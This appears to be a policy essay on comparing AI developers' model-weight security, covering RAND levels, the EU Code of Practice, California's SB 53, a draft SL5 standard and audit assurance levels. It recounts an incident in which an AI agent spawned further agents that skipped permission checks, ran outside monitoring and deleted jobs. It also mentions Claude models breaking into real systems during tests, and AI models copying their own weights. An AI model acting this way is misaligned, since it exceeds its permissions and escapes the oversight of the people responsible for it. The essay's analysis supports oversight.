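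The number of failed attempts also matters, but companies rarely publish how many attacks they have stopped. A company breached once in two hundred serious attempts has a good record, unlike one breached on the only attempt. A single breach also tests only one of the 38 routes that Nevo and colleagues listed, so the company could be strong on the rest, or could fix that route and still be weak on many others.

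Having no publicly known breaches is even less informative, because outsiders hear about so few attacks. Ladish argues that most attacks by states are never detected, on the grounds that most names on leaked American target lists don't appear in public reports of breaches.

A year without a reported theft is weak evidence that a company's security is strong. Suppose, hypothetically, that a weak company has a 50 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a year, a strong one has a 10 percent chance, and one theft in five becomes public. The weak company then has a 90 percent chance of a year with no reported theft, and the strong one has a 98 percent chance. After such a year, an analyst who had thought the company equally likely to be weak or strong would be 52 percent confident that it was strong. If every theft became public, the analyst would be 64 percent confident.

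An incident at Anthropic, recounted by ai.rud.is, shows how a security failure can go unnoticed. An employee set an AI agent to work on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, it started further agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring. Staff noticed only because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Copying model weights deletes nothing, so a thief in the same position would not have been exposed this way. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such computers.

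### Companies that disclose more look worse, and better

Anthropic features heavily in any account of security failures, partly because it reports so many of its own. It disclosed both the missing filters and the runaway agents in its 186-page August report. OpenAI's break-in became public because the intruders were researchers who wanted to talk about it. A company that published nothing would have no public record of failures if no intruder spoke publicly, even if its security was poor.

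Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for voluntarily releasing embarrassing information. He also worries about what it left out, since Anthropic described the failures as only a "representative sample" and redacted some material. He finds the report mildly reassuring if the sample really is representative, but not if the worst failures were redacted.

Disclosure also distorts comparisons in the opposite direction, because analysts give companies credit for the controls they publish. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recognises Anthropic's progress towards SL4 because Anthropic listed its measures, and says that OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less detail. Since describing controls tends to raise a company's apparent level and describing failures tends to lower it, a company that cared only about its rating would publish its controls and hide its failures. An analyst who relied on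 public documents would then rank it above a more candid company with the same security.

Most of what outsiders know also comes from companies assessing themselves. Each company writes its own standard, interprets it, looks for violations and decides how serious they are. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported a few shortfalls, such as completing some tests three days late. All of them involved testing models for dangerous capabilities rather than security, and Anthropic concluded that they posed minimal risk. That conclusion may well have been correct, but nobody outside the company could have known whether the list of shortfalls was complete.

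An honest self-assessment can still be wrong. When Anthropic published its assessment of biological risk in its February 2026 report, its filters had been off for part of its traffic for about nine months without the company knowing. Anthropic revised the assessment for the worse in August.

Outside reviewers have reached mixed conclusions about Anthropic's reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. METR had seen material that the public hadn't. Neither finding is about weight security, but the second is a reason not to accept a company's conclusion just because its report is long.

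Even a company that searches its records thoroughly can miss incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. None involved theft of the models themselves. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and in a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company could now confirm that there were no other incidents. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

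## What would make the comparisons more reliable?

To place a developer on RAND's scale, an analyst needs to know which attacker the developer means to stop, which controls it uses, and whether those controls work. Disclosure rules can require developers to name the attacker, and shared standards can make their controls comparable. Only someone with access to the company can check whether the controls work.

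### Europe's rule: name the attacker

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its protections should stop. Under Measure 6.2, it implements protections that meet that goal.

The final text assigns no RAND level, but it borrows RAND's OC3 attacker category. Every signatory's goal has to cover "non-state external threats", which the Code's glossary defines in the same terms as RAND's OC3 outsider, except that the budget is in euros. Goals also have to cover insiders, the other half of OC3. Neither group is optional, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum. Judged by these attackers, every signatory's goal should therefore be SL3 or higher.

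The Code's broad definition of insiders covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy out their own weights. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, but its ASL-3 standard excludes employees who can get access to systems that process weights. The goal Anthropic gives EU regulators ought to be broader than the scope it has published.

Outsiders may never see that goal. Signatories describe their goals and protections in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the protections at a high level, but the Code doesn't explicitly require it to include the goal.

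Companies' other publications supply only some of the missing information. Anthropic has listed the attackers that ASL-3 excludes, but even the framework that OpenAI wrote partly to meet its EU obligations doesn't indicate how capable an attacker OpenAI has in mind.

The AI Office is much better placed than outside analysts to compare companies. Signatories must also tell it how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. Some companies may therefore be mapping their own protections to the RAND levels and sending the results to the Office. If companies published just their security goals, that would solve much of the problem of comparing them from outside.

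According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code also requires developers to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores a model's weights. This registry addresses RAND's worry about a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Developers must also restrict physical access to data centres and regularly inspect them for unauthorised people and devices. A signatory can depart from the listed measures if its alternatives achieve the same objectives.

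Three things still limit what a crosswalk could take from the Code:

- **Reliability.** The Code doesn't specify how often an attack should fail, so two companies could both aim to stop OC3 attackers and mean quite different things.
- **Timing.** Signatories may introduce their protections in stages as models become more capable.
- **Exemptions.** A model falls outside the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, more closed models will lose this protection, though their developers may keep it anyway.

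The Commission was due to gain powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can comply with the AI Act by means other than the Code, so even strict enforcement wouldn't give every developer a Security Goal.

### California's rule: publish the practices

California's Senate Bill 53 is less specific about attackers but requires more public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". They must also follow the framework, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

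| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | At least OC3-strength outsiders, plus insiders | Internal and external parties, with no minimum strength |
| Weights | All, until the developer publishes or securely deletes them, unless a downloadable model is more capable | Unreleased weights |
| Duty | Set a goal and meet it | Publish practices and follow them |
| Who can read the details | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, apart from redactions |

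A phrase as broad as OpenAI's "external and internal adversaries" would probably satisfy the California law. Developers may also redact details to protect their security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

The two rules would work well together if a developer put the Security Goal it has already defined for the EU in its California framework, though neither rule requires this. Everyone could then read the goal, and the state could hold the developer to it.

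### Turning SL5 into things an inspector can check

Experts can disagree about whether a company has met even a clear goal. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues leaves less room for this disagreement by setting specific requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026. The online edition, updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in ten families.

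The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Many of the controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of those blanks and adds guidance, so that everyone who adopts it works to the same requirements.

For example, NIST's control SC-29 requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for certain components, but leaves a blank for which components. Thiergart and colleagues fill the blank with the devices that encrypt traffic between data centres. Traffic on every such link must pass through at least two of these devices in a row, from different manufacturers. Under a related control, SC-8(1), the devices' encryption modules must also be validated at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard.

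The goal is to keep a state from reading a link's traffic even if it knows a flaw in one manufacturer's device. Experts could disagree about whether a company has achieved that, but inspectors should agree on how many devices the link has, who made them, and whether the validation certificates exist.

Passing the inspection doesn't prove that the company has met the goal. For example, two manufacturers might buy the same flawed chip from a third company, and the control would still count them as different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links against states, even with several encryptors in series.

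Other controls are harder to test because the draft doesn't specify the limit companies must meet. For example, SC-7(10) requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights, but each company sets its own limit. That limit should be low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales".

Suppose two companies each have a one-terabyte model. One limits transfers to 386 kilobytes per second, so copying the whole model would take a month. The other limits them to 32 kilobytes per second, so copying it would take a year. Both could report implementing SC-7(10).

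Even the stricter company might not hold out against an OC5 attacker, who can spend years on one operation. Stretching the theft to three years would take a limit of about 11 kilobytes per second. That is very roughly 1,800 words of plain text per second, shared by everyone outside the isolated system who uses the model. (The draft suggests ways to live with a tight limit, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave.)

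### What the SL5 draft leaves out

A company that met all 43 controls in the draft would still not be at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. They write that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, and they plan to map those controls in later versions. The draft has no measures specifically for AI models that try to steal their own weights, although many of its defences against states would help.

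Some of the hardware isn't ready either. The draft requires AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, part of that protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks.

The draft also doesn't fit a model that the public can use, because the SL5 network has no connections to the outside world. RAND's SL5 benchmark made an exception to its isolation requirement for serving users. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose best models may be worth more inside the company than as products. Such a developer could meet the standard for its internal model while running a nearly identical one for customers on less secure servers. An analyst would have to record which model the rating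 covers.

An SL3 standard would be more useful for most comparisons today, since the available estimates mostly put leading developers between SL2 and SL3. One may be coming, as NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security includes a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard". The agenda also lists a talk by Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on a framework for AI data centre security standards.

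Days after the workshop, NIST released a draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares AI data centres with traditional supercomputing sites to find gaps in their security. The law firm Wiley describes the draft's recommendations as basic in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft is more a basis for a future standard than a standard an analyst could use to rate a company.

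Even with shared standards, crosswalks will still require judgement. On its page for the SP 800-53 catalogue, NIST warns readers not to assume that controls are equivalent just because a table links them, and adds that such judgements can be subjective. Many companies already follow standards built on the same catalogue, such as FedRAMP, so a company could truthfully say that it meets many of the controls SL5 will need while still being very far from SL5.

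The draft also lets companies certify their own buildings. The chief security officer or a site security manager fills the role that the government has for secure facilities of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether this gives meaningful assurance. It gives very little for comparing companies, because a strict company and a lenient one could issue the same certificate.

### How sure is the auditor?

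Outside audits can make these comparisons more reliable, but audits vary in thoroughness. A team that interviews a few managers will learn much less than one that inspects the servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
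|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and wider checks of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
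| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's findings, including the RAND level it assigns. A careful AAL-2 audit could find that a company is only at SL1, and a light AAL-1 audit could report SL3. A crosswalk should therefore give both levels, so that readers who see "SL3 at AAL-1" know the rating depends heavily on what the company told its auditor. Most existing crosswalks probably wouldn't reach even AAL-1, because they are based on public documents.

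Brundage and colleagues describe four categories of risk that audits should cover: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security (which includes theft of AI models), and wider social harms. An audit can concentrate on some of these, so a developer that has "passed an audit" may not have been checked on how well it protects its weights.

They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would suit weight security well. If a developer moved copies of its weights to a new cloud provider the week after an audit, the old rating wouldn't cover those copies. Crosswalks currently tend to keep a rating until someone publishes a new policy.

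### Who could make companies comply?

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) consider how to enforce a security standard once one exists. They studied seven American compliance systems, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They describe three possible systems for AI, plus a fourth option that relies on self-regulation.

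| Option | How outsiders would check | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Inspections, audits and government attack tests | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Third-party audits and regular scans for flaws | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Third-party audits and regular scans for flaws | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No required checks | Low | Low |

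The ratings are the researchers' judgements about systems that nobody has built. These judgements are plausible, but a system can improve security without making companies easier to compare.

Government-enforced standards would probably help most with both. They are the only option for which Mitch and colleagues list goals for stopping state attackers, and they would cover every developer of high-risk models. Inspectors could suspend a company's operations and publicly disclose its failures. However, Congress would have to pass a new law to create these standards.

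Authorisation for federal use would create a new comparison problem. Its tiers would be High, Medium and Low, based on how sensitive the government's data is and how much harm a failure could do. An analyst would need another mapping to convert these tiers to RAND levels, and companies that don't sell to the government wouldn't have a tier.

Industry-led certification would include a public registry of certified companies, which would be useful to analysts. But joining would be voluntary, and Mitch and colleagues expect the standards might have to be lenient to attract members. If every developer qualified, the registry would be about as informative as METR's count of policies that mention weight security.

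### What the audits of late 2026 cover

By December 2026, outsiders had more access to AI companies than they had in January, when Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal. It is far from clear that this access will help anyone find out how well the companies protect their weights.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. All four are known mainly for studying what AI models can do and how they behave, which takes different skills from judging whether a criminal gang could break into a data centre.

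An embedded assessor who works inside a company for months could still see whether a second employee reads the access requests they approve, or whether people routinely get exceptions. METR's presence at both companies could also help, because one assessor could ask both the same questions. But each assessor with broad access is another potential insider threat.

Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work before anyone has settled whether their audits should cover the theft of model weights.

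Audits under Illinois's SB 315 will help map developers' security standards to RAND levels only if they check more than whether a developer followed its own framework. If an auditor confirmed that NVIDIA had followed its "rigorous security protocols", the company's RAND level would still be unclear.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

The most convincing check would be a realistic attempt to steal the weights. Imitating an OC3 outsider would cost up to $1 million, much less than the cost of training a leading model.

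One attempt wouldn't be enough, though. A company that stops only half of such operations would pass a single test half the time. It would pass three independent tests in a row only one time in eight, so three tests, costing up to $3 million in total, would be much better evidence.

This method becomes impractical at higher security levels, because an OC4 operation can cost ten times as much and an OC5 operation a thousand times as much. Nobody is likely to spend that on a test. Claims about SL5, and probably most claims about SL4, will have to rely on inspections and expert judgement.

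Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than developers sometimes suggest. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and hired attack testers under strict terms. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a shorter version. An invented example shows how little the public version would need to contain:

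> This statement covers all copies of the weights of Model X. The goal is SL3. Outside teams with OC3 resources tried three times to obtain the weights and failed, most recently in October 2026. The assurance level is AAL-2. One cloud provider refused to let the auditors inspect its buildings.

An analyst could use this to assign a level and would know about the main exception, while a thief would learn almost nothing about how to get in, except perhaps which kind of building to look at first.

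Independence is harder to arrange, because an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and requiring people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies.

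The proposal has a potential conflict of interest, since its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work from a growing market for audits. These organisations also know the most about what auditors need, so the conflict isn't a reason to reject the proposal. But it strengthens the case for having someone else decide who qualifies as an auditor.

Audits could also end up certifying paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and this risk is especially high for weight security. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has an insider-threat programme, a registry of its weights and a rule requiring two approvals, but a thief may take a copy that was never registered.

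NIST's catalogue already contains a partial remedy, SC-7(10), which requires organisations to prevent data theft and to test, at a frequency they choose, whether data can get out. The SL5 draft leaves that frequency blank, so a company could comply on paper by testing once every ten years. Requiring at least one test a year, by a team the company doesn't pick, would give analysts results they could compare across developers.
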